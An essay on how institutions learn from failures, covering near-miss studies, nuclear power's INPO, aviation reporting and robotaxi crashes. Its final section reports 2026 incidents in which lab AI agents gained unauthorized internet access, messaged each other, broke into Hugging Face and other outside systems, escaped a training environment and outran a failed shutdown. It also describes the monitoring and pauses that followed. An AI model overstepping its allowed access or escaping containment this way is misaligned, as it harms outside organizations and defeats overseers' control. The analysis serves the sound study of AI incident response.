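They then tried a more reliable method on about 111,600 transplants, to test whether a recent death affects the next few operations. When one patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher. The average risk was about 1.1%. Deaths two to ten operations earlier generally made no difference. However, this method can detect only quick learning. Transplants at a hospital were about nine days apart on average, so ten operations cover roughly three months. If a hospital spent a year revising its procedures, the method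 would miss any improvement that followed.

The paper does not claim that organizations never learn from failure. It lists both the rocket study and the airline study, but its criticism weakens the airline study less, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years and were mainly interested in the variety of causes. I would therefore put more weight on their finding than on any estimate of how much more organizations learn from failure than from success.

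### Learning from one event

Most institutions never have 1,346 events to study. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organizations learn from very few. They can collect more details and interpretations of each event, or they can imagine events that almost happened or might have. Both methods have limits. People need to agree on what an event meant before they can act together, but they can easily agree on a wrong account. And as Haunschild and Sullivan note, airlines cannot simulate every combination of faults that might cause trouble.

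Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) observes that commercial aviation has fewer accidents to learn from as it gets better at preventing them, and recommends studying ordinary flights too.

How much one accident should change an institution's mind depends on how much it knew before. Suppose a chemical plant expects one accident every ten years, and then has one in the next year. A simple Bayesian calculation treats the earlier estimate as if it came from a record of past years, then adds the new year and the new accident to that record:

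new expected rate = (past accidents + 1) / (past years + 1)

| Evidence behind the estimate | Rate before | Rate after the accident | Rate after nine more years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 10 years | 0.10 a year | 2/11, or 0.18 a year | 2/20, or 0.10 a year |
| 10 accidents in 100 years | 0.10 a year | 11/101, or 0.11 a year | 11/110, or 0.10 a year |

The same accident raises the estimate by 82% in one case and by 9% in the other. So two managers can reasonably disagree about whether an accident was a fluke. With a new AI model, much of the disagreement will probably be about how many years of evidence the record of older models should count for. Managers who count that record in full will treat the accident as bad luck, even if the new model behaves differently from the older ones.

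### Why lucky escapes reassure people

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, so organizations should be able to learn from it without suffering that harm. Cooke (2003) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that many disasters happened because organizations ignored such warnings. Hindsight exaggerates this link, because investigators who start from a disaster rarely count the similar warnings that led to nothing. Experiments avoid this problem by having every participant judge the same decision and varying only its outcome.

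Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both differently from the one who failed. They seem to have judged the manager by the result, even when luck had produced it.

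In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking managers to estimate the risk may therefore not reveal that a near miss has made them more willing to go ahead.

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose all accidents at a chemical plant are gas leaks, and the wind determines whether the gas reaches a nearby town. The managers think half of all leaks will, because one of two earlier leaks elsewhere reached a town. The plant then has a leak, and the wind blows the gas away from the town. The managers should now expect more leaks, but lower their estimate of the chance that each one reaches the town from one in two to one in three.

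If managers based their estimate of the leak rate on ten years of evidence, the expected number of harmful leaks rises after a harmless one, from 0.05 a year to about 0.06. If they based it on a hundred years, the number falls to less than 0.04. A harmless leak should therefore worry managers who knew little about how often leaks occur, and may reasonably reassure those who knew a great deal. Institutions facing a new technology usually know little. The calculation also assumes that the wind will be as variable next time, and managers should check this before they feel reassured.

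How people describe a near miss also affects how careful they are afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to Peter Sandman, who writes about risk communication, people take far fewer precautions after hearing that good preparation prevented the harm, while those who hear that luck prevented it take about as many as people who never heard of the event.

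Organizations can do better than the people in these experiments. In the airline study, incidents were events that did not meet the definition of an accident. When an airline's incidents were more varied, it had fewer of them later. An increase of one standard deviation in variety lowered the later rate by about 0.8 incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of 1.72. Some of these incidents were more serious than a near miss, but the result suggests that an organization can learn without waiting for someone to get hurt.

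BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA catalogued near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of projects. Columbia launched when reporting was low. But employees choose what to record, so a rise in reports may come from better reporting, more danger or both. The experiments are stronger evidence that near misses mislead individuals, while the NASA and airline data are better evidence of what a whole organization can do about it.

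### How drug companies forget

Organizations can forget a lesson even after it has changed a routine. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organizations shift their focus back and forth between safety and other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. They developed the idea from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and, later, Columbia, then tested it on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

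UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 drug companies studied had a serious drug error. The researchers defined this as a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning on the label or a refusal by the Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug. Afterward, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. Their caution then wore off, and they turned their attention back to other goals.

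The pattern fits the theory, but these measures show what companies worked on, not how safe their drugs were. Some of the extra testing may also have been unavoidable, because a drug the FDA has refused may need more trials to get approved. Francisco Polidoro said that no company in the sample excelled at both safety and innovation. That may depend partly on the measures, since a company could make its testing safer without publishing more articles.

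The researchers blame forgetting on staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro considers complacency the most common cause. It is hard to prevent because effective safety measures help to produce it. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how early success in preventing another failure gives an organization a false sense of security, just as the press and public lose interest. A team may therefore find it harder to defend its budget after three years of preventing accidents than right after an accident.

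Some relaxation is reasonable, and the chemical plant example gives a rough sense of how much. The expected accident rate would take nine years without an accident to return to its earlier level, whether the original estimate rested on ten years of evidence or a hundred. With ten years of evidence, two years without an accident would lower the expected rate only from 0.18 to 0.15. Managers who dropped the new precautions then would be forgetting faster than the evidence justified, unless they had learned something else, such as that the faulty equipment was gone.

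Organizations also need to discard knowledge that no longer applies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* notes that learning often depends on forgetting. A lab that keeps every check it has introduced will spend staff time on faults its current models cannot have. Staff need to know why the lab introduced a check to discard it safely, and labs tend to lose that knowledge when people leave.

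### When avoidance stops the learning

Organizations can also learn too much from a bad experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People repeat what worked and avoid what did not. If they overrate an option, they keep using it and more experience corrects the mistake, but if they underrate it, they stop using it and never find out that they were wrong.

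Suppose 90 hospitals try an AI tool that does better than their doctors in two months out of three, and each hospital drops the tool if its first month is bad. On average, 30 hospitals will drop it and go on believing that it does not work, while the other 60 keep learning about it. This can happen even if no one at the 30 hospitals is timid or badly informed. An institution can therefore look rigid without feeling threatened, so threat rigidity may not explain every narrow response.

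Partial avoidance can have a similar effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to people who use a disappointing option less often but do not abandon it. If they have misjudged it, they correct the mistake more slowly because they collect less evidence about it.

A ban or permanent shutdown prompted by one institution's bad experience can stop every institution it covers from learning more. If a regulator bans AI tools for reading emergency scans after one misses a stroke, no hospital under its authority can show that later tools are better. The ban will also seem to work, because banned tools can't miss strokes and nobody will blame the ban for strokes that doctors miss but a better tool would have caught. Institutions may also lose what they already know as specialists leave and test data go out of date. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*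 (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models an extreme version of this loss, in which each accepted opportunity adds to the decision-maker's knowledge and each rejection resets that knowledge to a baseline.

Avoidance is still right when the next failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because no information would justify the experiment. It also makes sense when a safer option does nearly the same job, or when people can learn what they need with less risk elsewhere. The regulator could ban the scanning tools in emergency rooms but let researchers run them on old scans whose correct diagnoses doctors already know. Hospitals would avoid the risk to patients, and the regulator would still find out whether the tools improved.

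## How outside bodies make lessons last in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

In nuclear power and aviation, outside bodies do part of the learning. They question managers, keep records and remain after those managers leave. Driverless-car companies have had less outside scrutiny and record-keeping, so more has depended on who was in charge when something went wrong.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

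On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer had written memos about it, but no clear warning had reached other plants by the time of the accident.

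President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission two weeks later, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It found problems with the operators, but also with the company's managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

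MIT Technology Review quotes Kemeny on one witness, a manufacturer's head of training who was proud of his improvements. The witness said the most important was barring engineers from training operators, because engineers could not talk in a way people understood. Operators trained that way would have had little knowledge to draw on when a plant did something the lectures had not covered.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* criticized the NRC for being so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC labeled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it.

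A single-loop response would have been to replace the valve and retrain the crew. The commission wanted the industry to stop assuming that a plant was safe if it met the regulations.

### Inspections, grades and embarrassed executives

The utilities incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

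INPO sends a team of about 20 people to inspect each plant, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Some are on loan from other plants, so an operator may have her work checked by someone who does the same job elsewhere. The team judges the plant against INPO's own objectives, which are stricter than the NRC's legal minimum, and leaves the company to decide how to meet them. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months.

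Each plant then gets a grade, which chief executives hear at a conference with their peers. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

Grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* says that the industry's collective insurer takes them into account. It also says that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay start-ups until they had fixed specific problems. INPO has no legal power to order either step.

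Executives put up with it because an accident at a badly run plant could close well-run plants too. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* for this predicament. He conducted well over a hundred interviews, described safety practice before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and credited INPO with much of the improvement. Unlike AI labs and robotaxi companies, most utilities sold electricity in their own regions without competing for customers, so sharing a lesson with another utility did them little commercial harm.

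The NRC backs this system with its power to close a plant. Some members of Congress worried about its relationship with INPO and asked their auditors at the General Accounting Office to investigate. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that NRC inspectors stationed at each plant could not keep INPO's evaluations or base regulatory action on them, but had to read them and check that the company had reported every significant safety problem. An executive who ignored a problem INPO had found therefore had reason to expect that the NRC would hear about it.

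### How much safer the reactors became

According to figures presented by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the median American reactor was available to produce about 91% of its maximum output in every year from 2007 to 2014. In 1980, by a slightly different measure, American reactors produced less than 60%. These numbers are better evidence of reliability than of safety, but the two overlap because faults often force a plant to shut down.

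No American nuclear plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that this is weaker evidence of lower risk than it seems. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident and have run for more than 4,500 since. If the yearly risk had never changed, a single serious accident would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first 500 reactor-years.

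Near misses also continued. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin lining holding in the pressurized water. Some old problems also remained. The watchdog group POGO reported in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that at least 62 plants had not made all the high-priority safety improvements they needed, and that the NRC had called some of these issues "resolved" as early as 1978. The "resolved" label looks a lot like the "generic" label the Kemeny Commission had criticized.

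INPO has lasted, and in July 2026 it accepted its first developer of advanced reactors, as the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports. It was also a new kind of response. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes it as unusual that the utilities chose to oversee INPO while giving it authority over each of them. Threat rigidity predicts that control will move to a company's own top managers. The test about centralized control fits less well here, because the utilities gave up some control permanently, and to one another.

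### What secrecy costs

The remaining test is whether an institution gathered more kinds of information, and the answer differs for the industry and the public. INPO analyzes faults at each plant and warns the others, which nobody did effectively after the 1977 near miss. But its reports are confidential, so the public doesn't see them. Managers are presumably franker with inspectors when neither reporters nor opponents of nuclear power will read the reports.

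GAO found that this secrecy had spread to the regulator. The NRC was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year, but in about 12 cases over two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already alerted the industry. In one case, NRC staff had been drafting a warning about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants but dropped it when INPO's private report appeared. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless. The public could still read plants' own reports of individual events, but residents near a fourth plant with the same valves would not have learned that the NRC saw a wider problem.

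Private inspection can also become an excuse for weaker public inspection. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that regulation tightened after the accident and then came under attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s.

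### Confessing to NASA

Aviation's best-known reporting system also came after a near miss that others never heard about. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

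The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She reports what happened to NASA on a form with her name on a strip at the top. Analysts read the report and may call her to ask why the instruction was easy to mishear. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to her as proof that she filed, and removes details that could identify her from the report. It adds the report to a public database and can alert the FAA if the hazard looks urgent.

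The FAA may still discover a pilot's mistake on radar and record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her license if she filed a report with NASA within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and she had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can enforce its rules with evidence it finds itself, but it cannot use her report. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities.

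The system's reports are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because pilots choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to.

### Investigation without blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the FAA, which may have approved the aircraft or procedure at fault. Investigators gather facts with technical help from companies such as the airline and the manufacturer, and publish much of the evidence. The board's members then determine the probable cause and make recommendations. They cannot force anyone to comply, but they publicly grade each reply with labels such as "Open–Acceptable Response".

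The board applies the same rules to road crashes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), about a woman's death in Tempe, Arizona, opens by stating that the board's investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine liability. Federal law bars using any part of such a report in a lawsuit for damages. A company that explains its mistakes to the board is therefore less likely to have the board's conclusions used against it in court.

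The separation is incomplete because police and prosecutors run their own cases. In Tempe, the NTSB blamed both the test car's distracted operator and the company's poor safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Aviation does well on three of the tests. Its reporting system gathered accounts that no one had been collecting nationally, reporting one's own mistakes to a space agency was a new idea, and the system has lasted for half a century. Control is also dispersed, since NASA receives the reports, the NTSB finds the cause and the FAA makes the rules. It is harder to credit these bodies with reducing recurrence. Flying has become much safer, but engines, navigation and cockpit warnings have also improved. The airline statistics discussed earlier at least suggest that a varied record of incidents helps.

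### Uber after Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software's classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. The software did not identify the coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it, so the response depended on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone.

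Uber had removed other protections earlier. Its software switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because engineers thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. In those simulations, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

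Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, a week before Arizona's governor suspended them. KQED reported that in May Uber left the state, eliminating about 300 jobs, and brought in a former NTSB chairman to advise it on safety culture. Uber also commissioned an outside review.

Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on. Uber set up a safety department independent of its developers, hired people with aviation safety experience and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Engineers also changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

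Uber's simulation showed that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test of how the car would handle a different crash, because engineers had studied this one more closely than any other. The NTSB concluded only that the changes "begin" to address the company's deficiencies.

Uber expected to need until 2024 to complete its new safety management system. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless-car unit to Aurora, another developer, so we can't tell whether the new routines would have lasted at Uber. Arizona had learned less than Uber. When the NTSB reported, 20 months after the death, the state still had no safety-focused process for approving tests.

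### Cruise after October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the frontal collision for one from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but that an attentive one would not have driven on. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how the company dealt with regulators, drawing on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report.

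Early news stories left out the human driver's role, and Cruise's executives became fixated on correcting them. One wrote that the company was "under siege", and another referred to "media and enemies". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, chose which part of the video reporters would see and said that nothing would go to the media without his approval. Staff believed they faced an external threat, and their attention narrowed, as the threat-rigidity thesis predicts.

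At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues online that the car had dragged the woman, and more than 100 Cruise employees knew before the day's briefings began. Notes from a meeting to prepare for one briefing called the dragging "the biggest issue". Yet Cruise's chief legal officer went into briefings without knowing about it. Others decided to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept state and federal regulators from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

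Control became centralized for some tasks but was missing for others. Vogt personally cut video clips after midnight, but no one took charge of what regulators would be told, even though more than 200 people passed through the online "war room". He and the chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the accident, while the crisis was still growing.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

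Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere, recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, and that Cruise had offered California $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

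### The two companies compared

| Test | Uber after March 2018 | Cruise after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of information | Yes, from the NTSB, an outside review and employees' safety concerns | Not at first; outside reviews came after the suspension |
| Control moved back | The training and operational safety teams moved out of the operations department into a new safety department | Executives controlled the media message, then much of the leadership left |
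| New or familiar response | Both: new monitoring and a return to two operators | A familiar press defense, followed by a technical fix |
| Lasted, with less recurrence | Unknown: little driving before the sale | Unknown: GM ended the robotaxi business |

Uber clearly comes out better than Cruise, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two investigations covered different things. The NTSB examined how Uber ran its tests and what it changed over 20 months. Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise talked to officials, finished within about three months and left the company's safety processes to others. An equally close look at Uber's messages on the night of the Tempe crash might have found some of the same panic. Both companies also left the business, so we can't judge which one learned by whether it survived.

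### Waymo's freeway pause

California's DMV used its powers again on November 11, 2026, against Alphabet's Waymo. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV called the construction incidents "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

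Waymo went further than the order required. It stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

So far, Waymo has done poorly at preventing repeat incidents. It had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and this was its second freeway halt of the year.

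The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, which gives the company more reason to find the cause than a ban of fixed length would. But the order covers both testing and operating driverless cars, according to a DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo may therefore have to gather its evidence from simulations, closed tracks or cars with a human at the wheel.

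### What the learning cases share

In nuclear power and aviation, people outside the company regularly see the facts, and those who disclose a mistake get some protection. That protection is limited, because someone else can still punish them. The arrangements are also permanent, so a new chief executive cannot quietly end them. Uber had a temporary version of these arrangements in the NTSB's investigation and Uber's own outside review. Cruise had regulators too, but its staff treated them as people to win over.

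These features may not have caused the learning, though anyone who wants to copy INPO for AI is relying on the assumption that they did. Writers study INPO because nuclear power improved. They seldom write books about industry bodies that inspected and graded but achieved nothing, so we don't know how many of those bodies had the same features.

The features also came with other advantages. After 1979 the utilities faced tougher federal rules as well as INPO's inspectors, and they had few direct competitors. They had also just seen how frightened the public could become. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much each feature contributed. Causation may even run the other way, since companies that already want to learn are more willing to let inspectors in.

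Researchers could settle part of the question using the grades INPO has given plants for decades. They could check whether plants with poor grades went on to have more trouble, and whether those that acted on INPO's criticism had less. They would need access to the grades, which INPO keeps confidential.

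## How labs responded when their models broke into outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI labs discovered that models under test had entered other organizations' systems. The labs had no equivalent of INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization, to inspect them on a schedule or warn one lab about another's mistake. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what the labs chose to publish and what reporters could add for information about these incidents.

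### Responses that make the news

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used media reports to study how institutions respond to AI incidents in general. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections, including one run by the OECD, and used one article for each. A language model identified the actions each article described and sorted them by type, producing labels for 6,893 entries.

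The researchers started from an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk, but the list didn't cover many of the actions in the articles. They added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. These account for 37% of the labels in two of the collections and 42% in the OECD's. More than three quarters of the classified entries include at least one of the four.

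Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a response that can prolong harm, because it delays information that regulators and courts need before they can act. Media reports probably understate denial, since an incident that a company keeps quiet produces no article. The classification also doesn't record whether anyone carried out the actions a company announced, so the data show how institutions present themselves after an incident more reliably than what they changed.

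Problems can also start before an incident, when staff find a flaw and their colleagues do nothing about it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teams, which attack a model to find its flaws. They concluded that organizational resistance and inertia made this work less effective. Drawing on earlier research, they also warned that red teaming can become a formality and that companies have a reputational reason to keep the results private.

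The interviews are limited evidence about large labs. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, and most dealt with harmful content rather than break-ins. Still, OpenAI's own account of the summer describes a similar failure to act on what staff had seen.

### OpenAI's missed warning and first pause

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and some internet access that the run's rules did not allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, admits that the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of these findings. They repaired the faults they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had internet access again without permission,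 and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The July 5 repair was single-loop learning, and a reasonable security engineer with the same facts might have done the same. Another team had the facts that would have raised the larger question of whether these models would stay inside a test at all.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. It told the public about the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

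OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after that alert and about eight weeks after the first warning signs. It could have kept quiet for longer, since the relevant laws in California and New York required disclosure only of far more dangerous incidents.

OpenAI stopped work in stages, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's own staff reviewed the halted workloads one at a time and judged when each was safe to restart.

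OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, after it was over. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the same day that the models had hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, in addition to Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety framework. Since it was dealing with both in the same few weeks, nobody can tell how much the breach alone would have changed.

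### What OpenAI changed

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not monitor the tests in which the breach began. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the system used for evaluations had no monitoring by default.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitoring system raises its most severe alert, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules directly address what went wrong in May.

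The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The lab has little computing power to spare, so continuing to use that much on monitoring is a better sign of commitment than a one-time repair, though a future manager could quietly cut it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But engineers had improved the monitor using what they learned from the incident, so the result has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

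OpenAI also expanded training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Models that could not succeed within the rules had kept trying outside them. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages.

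The new training goes further than patching. A patch is meant to block a model that is expected to keep looking for a way out, whereas the new training is meant to reward models for more than finishing the task. The training may not work, and a model that learns to stop when engineers are watching might not stop elsewhere.

### The second escape

The new arrangements were tested on September 20. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

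Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents were active in outside systems for more than a week before an alert led OpenAI to them. OpenAI's ability to stop the model had improved much less. The August rules required staff to stop a run within half an hour of a severe alert that they could not explain, so unless this alert had a lower grade, the human safeguard seems to have failed along with the automatic one. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach as insufficient.

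On September 25, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Transluce, an outside AI evaluation group, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed that detail.

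Hours after disclosing the review, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no criterion that outsiders could check. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training restarted on October 1 after 11 days. That would mean training stopped on September 20, the day of the escape, although Condon dates the decision to September 25. OpenAI may have stopped training immediately and announced it five days later.

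After a second escape, OpenAI resumed training in offline environments, a remedy an outsider had pointed toward two months earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth in July that OpenAI's test environment had never been truly sealed. She had once audited nuclear plants, which often physically cut critical systems off from the internet. OpenAI had reason to prefer a less drastic remedy, because some useful training needs outside information.

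### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic had an early warning too. In April it disclosed that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorized access. Booth writes that the company realized this after a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the models did not technically escape, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) also judged that the models had misbehaved. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The assessment found no attempt at concealment.

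How a lab explains a break-in affects what it learns. If the only fault was a wrong setting, engineers correct it and go back to work, but if the model should also have detected that it was in an outside system, researchers have to study the model too.

Anthropic also changed its mind about pausing. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had earlier seen no immediate need for a pause as long as it followed its safeguards. At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause lasted several weeks, covered unreleased models and followed two incidents reported in late July. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. It also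 agreed to an independent review by METR. Like OpenAI's first pause, this one became public only afterward, so outsiders could not observe how the company used the time.

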